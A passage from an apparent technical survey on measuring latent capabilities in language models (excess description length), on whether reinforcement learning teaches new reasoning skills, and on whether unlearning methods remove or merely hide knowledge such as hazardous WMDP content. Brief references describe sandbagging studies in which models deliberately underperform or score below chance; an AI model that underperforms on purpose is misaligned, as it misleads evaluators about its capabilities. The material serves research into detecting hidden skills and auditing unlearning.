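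Donoway and colleagues explain that the difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent skill, while teaching a missing one takes much more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests telling the two apart by how many weights training has to change. Donoway and colleagues instead measure excess description length (EDL), which is how much information the model absorbs between the first score and the second.

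### How to calculate excess description length

EDL treats a model's uncertainty as a cost. If the model gives the correct label a probability of *p*, that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. A 50% guess costs 1 bit, a probability of 93% costs about 0.1 bit, and certainty costs nothing. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before training on an example, record what its correct label costs under the current model.
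2. Train the model on that example, then move on to the next one.
3. Add up the costs of all *n* labels. Only the first pass through the examples counts, though training can continue afterwards.
4. Measure the finished model's average cost per label on new examples, multiply it by *n*, and subtract the result from the sum.

As a formula, this is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *n* · *L*_test(θ*)

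where ℓ is the cost of label *y*ᵢ for input *x*ᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on that example, and *L*_test(θ*) is the finished model's average cost on new examples.

The name comes from data compression. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. She sends them one by one, using a code that is shorter for answers the model gives a higher probability, and both people train their copies on each answer as it arrives. The sum in step 3 is the length of her message. The amount subtracted in step 4 is how long a message answering the same number of new questions would be if both people had the finished model from the start. The difference is the information that training put into the weights and that helps with new questions.

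The table compares two hypothetical models that learn from 100 yes/no labels, each starting at a loss of 1 bit per label and ending at 0.1. One learns everything from the first example, while the other's loss falls in a straight line across all 100.

| | Learns from one example | Learns steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first label | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Cost of the other 99 labels | 9.9 bits | about 54 bits |
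| Total | 10.9 bits | about 55 bits |
| 100 × final loss | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| EDL | 0.9 bits | about 45 bits |

Both models start and finish with the same loss, but the second absorbs about 50 times as much information. The first model's result is what we would expect if it already had the skill and the example only prompted it to use it.

One example can bring out a skill if the model is choosing among things it can already do. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem". Suppose a model can follow eight rules and assigns them equal probability. An answer that only one rule would produce takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode, and it identifies the rule to follow. Learning the rule from scratch would usually take many more examples.

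### Why a low value is not enough

A model that learns nothing also has an EDL near zero. If the yes/no labels are random, each one takes about 1 bit to encode during training and about 1 bit afterwards, so for 100 labels the calculation gives 100 − 100 = 0. The model may memorise the training labels, but this doesn't help it predict new ones.

Too little training can have a similar effect. Donoway and colleagues work through a toy skill made of many separate pieces, where each example teaches one piece at random. Suppose there are 100 pieces, and knowing a piece saves 1 bit whenever it comes up. Their formula gives these values:

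| Training examples | Total EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 179 | 53 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 0.10 bits |

With ten examples, this taught skill has a lower EDL than the skill that one example brought out (0.9 bits), but the model has learned less than a tenth of the taught skill. A fair comparison therefore needs models that reach similar performance.

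How EDL per example changes with dataset size also helps tell the two apart. EDL in effect adds up how many more bits it took to encode each label during training than it would take with the finished model. For the taught skill, EDL per example rises at first, because a finished model trained on more examples has learned more of the pieces, which widens the gap. It falls once most examples repeat what the model has already learned. For the skill that one example brings out, total EDL stays at 0.9 bits, so EDL per example falls from the start.

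### Experiments that varied prior knowledge

*Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied EDL to several families of language models. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance. Teaching a missing skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. EDL also helped predict when training a small adapter would work less well than training all the weights.

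These comparisons could be misleading if the taught tasks were harder, so Donoway and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on prior knowledge with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and a small model called TinyStories-1B. Teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The trend in EDL also changed from the one typical of teaching to the one typical of a latent skill. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero.

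The experiment with prior teaching is the best evidence for the method, because the researchers knew which models had the skill. It doesn't establish a general threshold in bits between old skills and new ones. A model that knows addition but not multiplication may learn multiplication faster than a model that knows neither, and its EDL could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

### What can distort the measure

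Answer format can make a model seem to learn more than it does. If the training answers all read "The answer is 57" and the model normally writes "57", the first few examples will mostly teach it to write the full sentence. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

EDL also depends on how the model is trained. With a lower learning rate, the model in the first column of the table might need ten examples instead of one to bring its loss down to 0.1. Its EDL would then be about 4.5 bits instead of 0.9, even though its weights held the same skill. Comparisons should therefore use the same training method.

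A strong lock could be a bigger problem. Fine-tuning recovered little of the intact skill in Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models, so an evaluator measuring EDL on such a model might see slow learning or almost none, and wrongly conclude that the skill was missing. Low EDL with a large improvement is good evidence of a latent skill, but high EDL is much weaker evidence against one.

### Skills that few inputs need

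Donoway and colleagues use another toy model to show how EDL can overlook rarely needed skills. They divide the inputs into separate groups, each with its own rule. If a rule applies to a share π of inputs and learning it saves Δ bits on each of them, the average saving is

π · Δ bits per example

A rule that saves 1 bit on half of all inputs saves 0.5 bits per example on average. A rule that saves 1 bit on one input in 1,000 saves only 0.001 bits on average, even though it may be just as hard to learn and much more dangerous.

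Suppose an evaluator trains a model on 10,000 varied examples, ten of which need the rare skill. If the model learns the skill steadily over those ten, they add only about 5 bits to EDL. Random variation could easily hide those 5 bits. If the number of bits needed to encode a typical label varies by 0.5 and the labels are independent, the total varies by about 50 bits.

The problem largely disappears if the evaluator trains and tests the model only on inputs that need the skill, since π is then 1. But the evaluator has to know which inputs those are. EDL can therefore help decide whether a suspected skill was latent, but it's a poor way to search a broad sample for skills that nobody suspects.

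### Comparing with a model that lacks the skill

An evaluator can make a fast improvement easier to interpret by training a second model, known to lack the skill, on the same examples in the same order and with the same learning rate. If the first model needs 1 bit to reach a given score and the second needs 45, the first probably had a head start. If both need about 1 bit, the task was easy to learn from those examples, and the fast improvement reveals little about what either model knew before.

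This would have helped with noughts and crosses in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging exercise, where one demonstration gave the models winning moves to copy. A model that had never learned the game could have copied them too.

Finding a suitable second model is the hard part. A smaller or older model may lack the skill, but it will usually also lack many other things that make learning faster. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had this problem when they compared the suspect models with a small model and mistook ordinary weakness for sandbagging. Ideally, the two models would differ only in the skill. Researchers can come close by removing the relevant material from one model's training data, or by teaching the skill to one of two identical copies, as in the multiplication experiment.

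Even a good comparison can show only that a model had a head start on a skill, not that it already had the whole skill. A model that can do every part of a task but has never combined them could learn the task almost as quickly as one that has. Whether combining existing abilities counts as a new skill is also central to the dispute over reinforcement learning.

### Many attempts before and after reinforcement learning

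Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, in which every example has a correct label. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model's own attempts, so researchers studying it have mostly relied on other evidence to tell whether a skill was brought out or taught.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training by giving them many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was correct, a measure called pass@*k*. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

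pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p*, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 1%, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 92%. Suppose training raises *p* to 60%. The chance with one attempt rises by 59 percentage points, but the chance with 256 attempts rises by only 8. If training only makes a model more reliable, most of the gain should disappear as the number of attempts, *k*, grows.

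Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original ("base") models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in Minerva, a mathematics test, than the trained version. In another experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

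A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

The researchers also tried distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat the base model at every number of attempts. This makes the reinforcement learning results more convincing, because it shows that pass@*k* can detect when training broadens a model's skills.

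### Changes to a few tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that reinforcement learning changes. They let a base model write solutions and checked, at each token, whether the trained model would have given a different token a higher probability. In four pairs of models, this happened at only about 1–4% of positions. The trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five, and typically second. The changes were concentrated where the base model was most uncertain.

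They then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, which reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the set-up almost guaranteed the result. Both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement produces essentially the text that the trained model would have written.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a more informative version. Their base model picked its tokens partly at random except where the two models' top choices differed, so the result could have been much worse than the trained model's. They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 competition mathematics problems, with these results for a single attempt:

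| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. The base model wrote everything else with its original weights, so it must already have been able to continue from a good choice, but it was much worse at making that choice. Simple rules didn't fix this. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain points, as the trained model often did, lowered its accuracy to 4.5%.

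A base model may almost never produce a solution even when every token in it is a plausible choice. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and these contained an average of 239 borrowed tokens each. Most were ordinary changes of wording. But if 20 of the borrowed tokens in a solution were essential, and the base model would have chosen each one correctly one time in three, it would have chosen all 20 correctly about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

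With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, in line with Yue and colleagues' results. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained model's choices can be more useful than its own pass@*k* suggests, and that their experiment doesn't show whether training created any new solutions.

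Akgül and colleagues' best evidence that no new skill is needed comes from a training method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. They collected a few hundred attempts by the base model and trained it, only at points where it had been uncertain, to favor the choices that led to correct answers. Every correct solution used in the training therefore came from the base model itself. The training took minutes on a single graphics processor, and the resulting model matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning when tested on mathematics.

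### Longer training and new combinations

Other researchers think that reinforcement learning can add skills. Zhang and colleagues cite two papers from 2025. *ProRL* argues that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both explanations. A small Qwen model solved 29 school mathematics problems after training that it had got wrong before, but the untrained model could also solve all 29 when it had 64 attempts. In another experiment, the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when they ignored formatting mistakes. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. It could also be a gain in reliability, since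 accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model can solve any problem that it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this question with a trillion-parameter model, far larger than those in the earlier comparisons. The share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on the first attempt kept rising. The paper calls the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening". This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can solve with a realistic number of attempts. But the paper also describes the discovered reasoning patterns as dormant in the pretrained model, so it doesn't claim that training created them from nothing.

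*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it complete longer chains of reasoning that it couldn't before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will solve it in about 12% of attempts. On any practical pass@*k* test, this would look like a new skill, although the model could already do every step.

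Training directly on the 20-step problem would probably fail. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, a problem with no correct attempts gives the training nothing to reinforce. The model would need to practise on easier problems first. The choice of training problems may therefore partly explain why some studies find new abilities and others don't.

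The evidence suggests that in short training runs on small models, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The case that it teaches new abilities is stronger for long runs and large models, but much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a new combination of existing skills counts as a new skill.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* proposes a reasonable first test, which is to check whether a trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. But a base model that fails 1,024 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so failing a fixed number of attempts can't show that a skill was absent. Allowing unlimited attempts would make every skill count as present because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random typing would eventually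 produce a correct solution.

Testing the steps of a problem separately would be more useful. If the base model can do each step on its own and fails only when it has to combine them, training has taught it to combine skills or to use them more reliably. If the trained model can do a step that the base model can't do under any prompt or after a little fine-tuning, the case for a new skill is much stronger.

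Tang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't invent mathematical concepts or proof techniques that were absent from the pretraining data. Researchers could test this with a comparison control. They would pretrain two models, leaving all text on a particular technique out of one model's data, and then give both the same long course of reinforcement learning. If only the model pretrained on text about the technique learned to use it, this would support the view that reinforcement learning brings out what is already there. If the other model also learned it, reinforcement learning must have taught it something new.

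## What remains after unlearning in dense models

The standard for unlearning is a model that never saw the subject in training. Retraining without the data to be forgotten would meet that standard exactly, but doing so for every request costs far too much, so developers adjust the existing model's weights. Most research has used dense models, which are not divided into experts and run every neuron on every token. Unlearning usually stops these models from giving the unwanted answers, but in many tests, much of the knowledge comes back after a change that could not have taught it to the model.

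### What counts as forgetting

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals. Approximate retraining aims for weights close to those that training without the forget set would have produced. Output suppression aims to make the forget set's content less likely while changing other outputs as little as possible. Suppression is sometimes the only practical goal, because nobody knows which texts taught the model a skill. But Network B, the toy network with a blocker, would achieve suppression perfectly with its adder intact, because it never outputs a sum without the trigger.

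Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a stricter definition. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, someone who studies the weights can do no better than guess:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

U(θ) denotes the weights after unlearning, Y the correct answer, and I mutual information, which here is the number of bits of information the weights contain about the answer. If both years are equally likely beforehand, weights that still hold the fact contain 1 bit. The definition works only for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

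### How the main methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards and raises the model's loss on the forget set. Nothing tells it when to stop, and Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, describe how it can wreck the whole model. **Gradient difference** adds a penalty for damage to the retain set:

*L* = −*L*_forget + α*L*_retain

Suppose a change to the weights raises the forget loss from 2 to 6 and the retain loss from 2 to 2.5. With α = 1, *L* falls from 0 to −3.5, so training would make the change. With α = 10, *L* rises from 18 to 19, so training would not make it.

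**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid. It minimises

*L* = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives a forget-set answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a constant. The push against each answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, it has the full strength of gradient ascent at the start and a fifth of that strength once *p* has fallen to a ninth of *p*₀. This makes NPO gentler than gradient ascent, although the push never quite reaches zero. Developers often add a retain penalty here too.

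**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on the hidden state at a chosen layer instead of the answer:

*L* = ‖*h*_f − *c*·*u*‖² + α‖*h*_r − *h*_r⁰‖²

Training pushes the hidden state on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction, scaled up by a constant, and keeps the hidden state on retain-set text close to its original value. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares this to flooding the network with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. The paper also tests a variant that adds a chosen direction to the original hidden state. With a random direction, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. With a direction associated with truthful answers, it fell to 28.2%, and the model also did better on a test of truthfulness. Two very different directions therefore suppressed the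 knowledge about equally well, as one would expect if the push obscures the facts without erasing them.

McKinney and colleagues' own method tries to do less collateral damage. It changes the weights by

θ′ = θ + η*G*⁻¹*g*

where *g* is the direction that most quickly suppresses the forget set, η sets the size of the step, and *G* measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the model's predictions on retain-set text. If two weights suppress the forget set equally well but one matters 100 times as much for the retain set, the method moves that weight only a hundredth as far. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, while accuracy on MMLU's general questions fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. The model's answers to ordinary instructions changed a little over half as much as they did under RMU.

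### Relearning some facts and testing others

An obvious test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and see how quickly the knowledge returns. But the fine-tuning may simply teach the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem in four steps:

1. Choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions).
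4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

Practice on the first group should make the model willing to answer again, but it can't supply the answers to the second group. If accuracy on those held-out questions rises well above guessing, the information was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger measured it with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

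They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, even though the unlearning used plain text and the retraining used multiple-choice questions. These figures are for unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. When they made RMU so strong that this accuracy dropped to 25%, retraining still recovered held-out answers.

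The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four options already earns 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. The model would then have recovered roughly 79% of its original margin above guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked their test on a model with facts they had hidden themselves. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, which lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35%. Retraining on some birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%, so the test can detect facts hidden in this way.

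A failure to recover anything is weaker evidence. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not recover the rest. The test also works poorly for skills, because learning one part of a skill such as programming gives the learner information about the other parts.

Unlearning was more successful in one experiment, in which Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. An early version of the experiment had found the opposite because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. In a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger warns that tests based on freshly taught facts may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. Jain and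 colleagues' experiments with thin wrappers suggest that fine-tuning may leave a shallower trace than pretraining.

### Fast relearning or ordinary learning?

The birthday experiment also helps to answer a common objection to relearning tests, that a capable model might quickly learn the material during the test itself. Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy on held-out birthdays was 31.2%. That is close to guessing, especially since it is the best result over several learning rates and training lengths, and the uncertainty from the number of questions is up to about 5.5 points. Ordinary learning therefore can't explain a rise to 83%.

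A reader of Roger's post raised a subtler version of the objection. Even if someone perfectly removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, its remaining knowledge might hint at what was missing, and a little new text about Harry Potter might let it infer the rest. This seems quite possible for connected knowledge. A model that knows the rest of organic chemistry could rediscover a missing reaction faster than a model that knows none. But a model can't infer an arbitrary birthday from its other knowledge, so the objection has little force against tests that use unrelated facts.

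For dangerous skills, the best comparison is again with a model that never saw the relevant texts, using test scores or EDL. Such a model rarely exists for large pretrained models, and a good substitute is to retrain on text that doesn't contain the answers.

### Training on harmless text

McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models for 200 steps, with eight texts per step. Models unlearned with RMU and another method, ELM, regained their original scores on WMDP's biology questions after training on Wikipedia text alone. So little general encyclopaedia text could hardly teach a model that much specialised biology. The researchers' own method held up better against Wikipedia text, but not against harmless biology papers.

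They also found a cheap way to suppress the knowledge again. They subtracted the original weights from the unlearned ones and added the difference to the fine-tuned model:

θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

This lowered accuracy even in models that had trained on part of the forget set. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could repeat the step after every job, but repeating it offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

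Why harmless text brings knowledge back is less clear. Results on an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that text restores more knowledge the closer its topic is to the unlearned material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that this comparison used different amounts of training for different texts. When they trained on each text for the same number of steps and recorded the best recovery at any step, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, even lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

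Yoon and colleagues think sentence form matters more. They used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. Then they tried to bring back those ten authors' full names with two kinds of training:

- **Same authors, different questions.** The model trained on questions such as where each of the ten was born. This text often contained the authors' names.
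- **Different authors, same question.** The model trained on questions that asked for the full names of other authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on text about the same authors recovered none of the ten names, but training on the same form of question recovered them within a few updates. Those questions didn't contain the names, so the model must have retained them. These facts were also learned through fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's more favourable result doesn't hold for every dataset of fine-tuned facts.

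To find out why, Yoon and colleagues measured the ratio of the model's loss on the standard opening of an answer ("The full name of the author is") to its loss on the name. The ratio rose during unlearning, so gradient ascent was suppressing the opening more than the name. This resembles a gate, because the name can follow once other training restores the opening. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the ratio settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer came back. The model also retained more information about other authors. Paraphrasing closes this route to the names, but they could still be in the weights and reachable by another route.

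### Compressing the model

Quantization makes a model smaller by rounding its weights to a few allowed values. It needs no forget-set text and no training, so if knowledge returns, the knowledge must have been in the weights already. A common form of rounding is

*Q*(*w*) = Δ · round(*w*/Δ), with Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1)

where *N* is the number of bits per weight and max|*w*| is the largest weight in a group. If the largest weight is 0.8, the allowed values are 0.1 apart at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so quantization undoes the change. At 8 bits, the allowed values are only 0.00625 apart, and the two weights stay different.

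*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of compression on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with a retain penalty kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average before compression and 83% after compression to 4 bits. The paper attributes this to how little unlearning changed the weights. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, at most about a thirtieth of the peak rate Meta used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Larger updates to selected parts of the network reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

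*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports four measures of forgetting for each method after compression to 4 bits. NPO with a retain penalty leaked more on all four than before compression, by between 0.4 and 49 points. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, leaked up to 71 points more. RMU leaked slightly less, although Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had hidden in their models. Quantization undoes changes that are small compared with the rounding, so a method can pass this test by making larger changes that still only hide the knowledge.

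### Reading the activations

Researchers can also look for leftover knowledge by training a probe to read a model's activations. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish texts that a model had memorised, such as a standard software licence, from paraphrases that it had not. They tested each probe on a text left out of its training, so that it could not succeed just by recognising particular words.

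In a small network trained to recite one secret sentence, four of five unlearning methods stopped the recitation, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100% after all five. In a version with nine secrets, directly editing the weights that held the association cut the probability of recitation from 0.978 to 0.00008, and the probe still scored 100%. Training the network to imitate a teacher that had never memorised the secrets also stopped the recitation, with almost no loss of general performance. The probe scored 92.2% on the resulting network, compared with at most 66.1% on the teacher.

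These results show that unlearned networks can keep an internal trace of having memorised a text, but not that anyone could recover the text. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the model still recited almost as well as before. The trace and the ability to recite are therefore at least partly separate.

The result for Pythia-70M itself is also hard to interpret. Gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 191 to about 10,200, yet the probe scored 92.9% both before and after. The probe's score is therefore little evidence that the model retained usable knowledge. An untrained, randomly initialised copy also showed more than half the trained model's average memorisation signal. The secret-sentence experiments are better evidence, because the researchers could compare the unlearned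 network with a teacher model that was never trained on the secrets.

Rupa and Andy also warn against treating a low probe score as proof of removal. Their method drove one probe's accuracy to 0%, but reversing that probe's answers would make it 100% accurate, so the activations still separated the two kinds of text completely. An auditor should look for a score near 50% and compare it with the score from shuffled labels.

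### Neurons that suppress an answer

None of these tests shows how the knowledge stays hidden. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the mechanism by estimating each neuron's influence on the unwanted answer:

*A* = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*

Here *h* is the neuron's activation and ∂*P*/∂*h* is how fast the answer's probability *P* changes as the activation rises. The score is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it.

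Suppose one neuron contributes +5 to an answer. Unlearning could erase the knowledge by reducing this to 0, or it could make another neuron contribute −8. The answer disappears in both cases, but in the second the +5 remains. Yang and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested increased negative influence much more than they reduced positive influence. They call the neurons that add this negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons".

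A second measurement supports this account for gradient difference. The researchers read the hidden state at each layer as if it were the model's final state, and checked whether it favoured the right answer over a random wrong one. A network with no information about the answer would favour the right one half the time. The unlearned network did so only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. Like the sandbagging models that scored below chance, it must have kept information about the right answer to favour the wrong one so consistently.

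Yang and colleagues then built SSIUU, a method that penalizes changes during unlearning to the influence of neurons that work against the answer. This pushes training to weaken the neurons that support it instead. The table shows accuracy on unlearned facts about celebrities after more training on 10% or 30% of the other unlearned facts, or on 1,000 unrelated instructions.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 10% | Llama 3.2, 30% | Llama 3.2, unrelated | Qwen2.5, 10% | Qwen2.5, 30% | Qwen2.5, unrelated |
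|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 42.9% | 23.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% | 13.0% |

Every model started at 0% because the test included only questions that it had answered wrongly after unlearning. Each question had three options, so new random guesses would score about 33%, and only results well above that are good evidence of leftover knowledge. By this standard, training on other unlearned facts exposed leftover knowledge after gradient ascent and RMU in both models, while training on unrelated instructions did so only after gradient ascent on Qwen. SSIUU never exceeded 33%, which is consistent with real removal, but a model that repeated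 its old wrong answers would also score low.

SSIUU did less well on the invented authors. Its score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 17.8 to 31.8 after training on a tenth of the unlearned facts. The score rose from 19.3 to 45.4 for gradient difference and from 14.0 to 88.0 for RMU. SSIUU therefore seems to remove more than the other methods do, but not everything.

### Where the leftover knowledge sits

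The evidence mostly suggests that gradient difference blocks a skill without removing it. In Deeb and Roger's hidden-birthday model, the layers that had learned the facts were unchanged, so later layers must have blocked the answers. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that something similar happens when all the layers can change, but they estimated each neuron's influence from a gradient, which describes only the effects of small changes. The evidence would be stronger if the answers returned after the suspected suppressor neurons were switched off.

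RMU may work differently, by keeping the model from reaching the knowledge rather than blocking it. Deeb and Roger point out that probes recover little of the hidden information from the activations of RMU models, yet some prompts can still get the models to reveal it. This is probably because RMU scrambles the hidden state before it reaches the layers that would retrieve the fact. Gradient difference might partly do this too. Yang and colleagues found most of its suppressing neurons in the parts of attention that decide which earlier words to draw on, and a disruption there could stop later neurons from receiving the name that the question asks about. In a mixture of experts, a shift in the router could have the same effect.

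Even if knowledge remains in the model but goes unused after unlearning, it wasn't necessarily stored in a rarely active part of the network. Before unlearning, the model answered the questions by default, so those inputs activated the relevant circuit. That circuit may have been active on most other text or on almost none. These experiments don't show which, because they don't measure how often the neurons behind a fact fire on ordinary text.

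In a direct test, researchers would find the neurons that support a fact in the original model and count how often those neurons fire on general text. They would then make the model unlearn the fact and ask about it again. If the neurons respond to the question as before, something later in the network is blocking their effect. If they no longer respond, the signal from the question is not reaching them.

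Two lines of work could make it easier to check whether unlearning has removed a fact. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues look for "concept vectors" in the weights by translating stored numbers into the words they make more likely, and propose checking how much unlearning changes these vectors. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* reproduces unlearning methods in a two-layer network whose knowledge researchers can read directly from its weights. This network is far simpler than a language model, but they can check whether a fact is gone without having to get the network to produce it.

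### Keeping the knowledge out

The surest way to avoid leftover knowledge is to filter the relevant texts out of the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes for open-weight models. Its title calls the resulting safeguards tamper-resistant. That is plausible because a filtered model has no suppressed circuit for fine-tuning to release, so it must learn the subject from new text. The right test is to fine-tune a filtered model and an unlearned one on the same dangerous material and compare how much of it each needs to reach the same score.

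Roger lists some difficulties with filtering. A large model may work out missing facts from related material, and a filter strict enough to prevent this could also harm useful related skills. Experiments on small models won't fully predict what a large model can infer, so the developer has to get the filter right in a single expensive training run. Roger also suggests training on false facts so that the model cannot tell which of its beliefs are true. The simplest version of this, training on wrong answers, failed the test with held-out facts.

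Distillation into a fresh network is a possible compromise. The developer first unlearns the material, then trains a randomly initialised network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. If those outputs contain no sign of a suppressed skill, training gives the new network no pressure to learn it. Suppose a fresh network copied Network B on ordinary sums only. Every output would be zero, so the fresh network would learn to output zero, which doesn't require an adder. But if the examples included the trigger, it would learn to add. Subtle traces in a language model's word probabilities might also pass some of the unlearned knowledge to the new network.

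Rupa and Andy's imitation experiment doesn't count against this approach, because their student was the network that had already memorised the secrets. Training required it to change its outputs, but not to discard its old internal structure. A randomly initialised student would start without that structure. Running the same probe on both kinds of student would show how much the initialisation matters.

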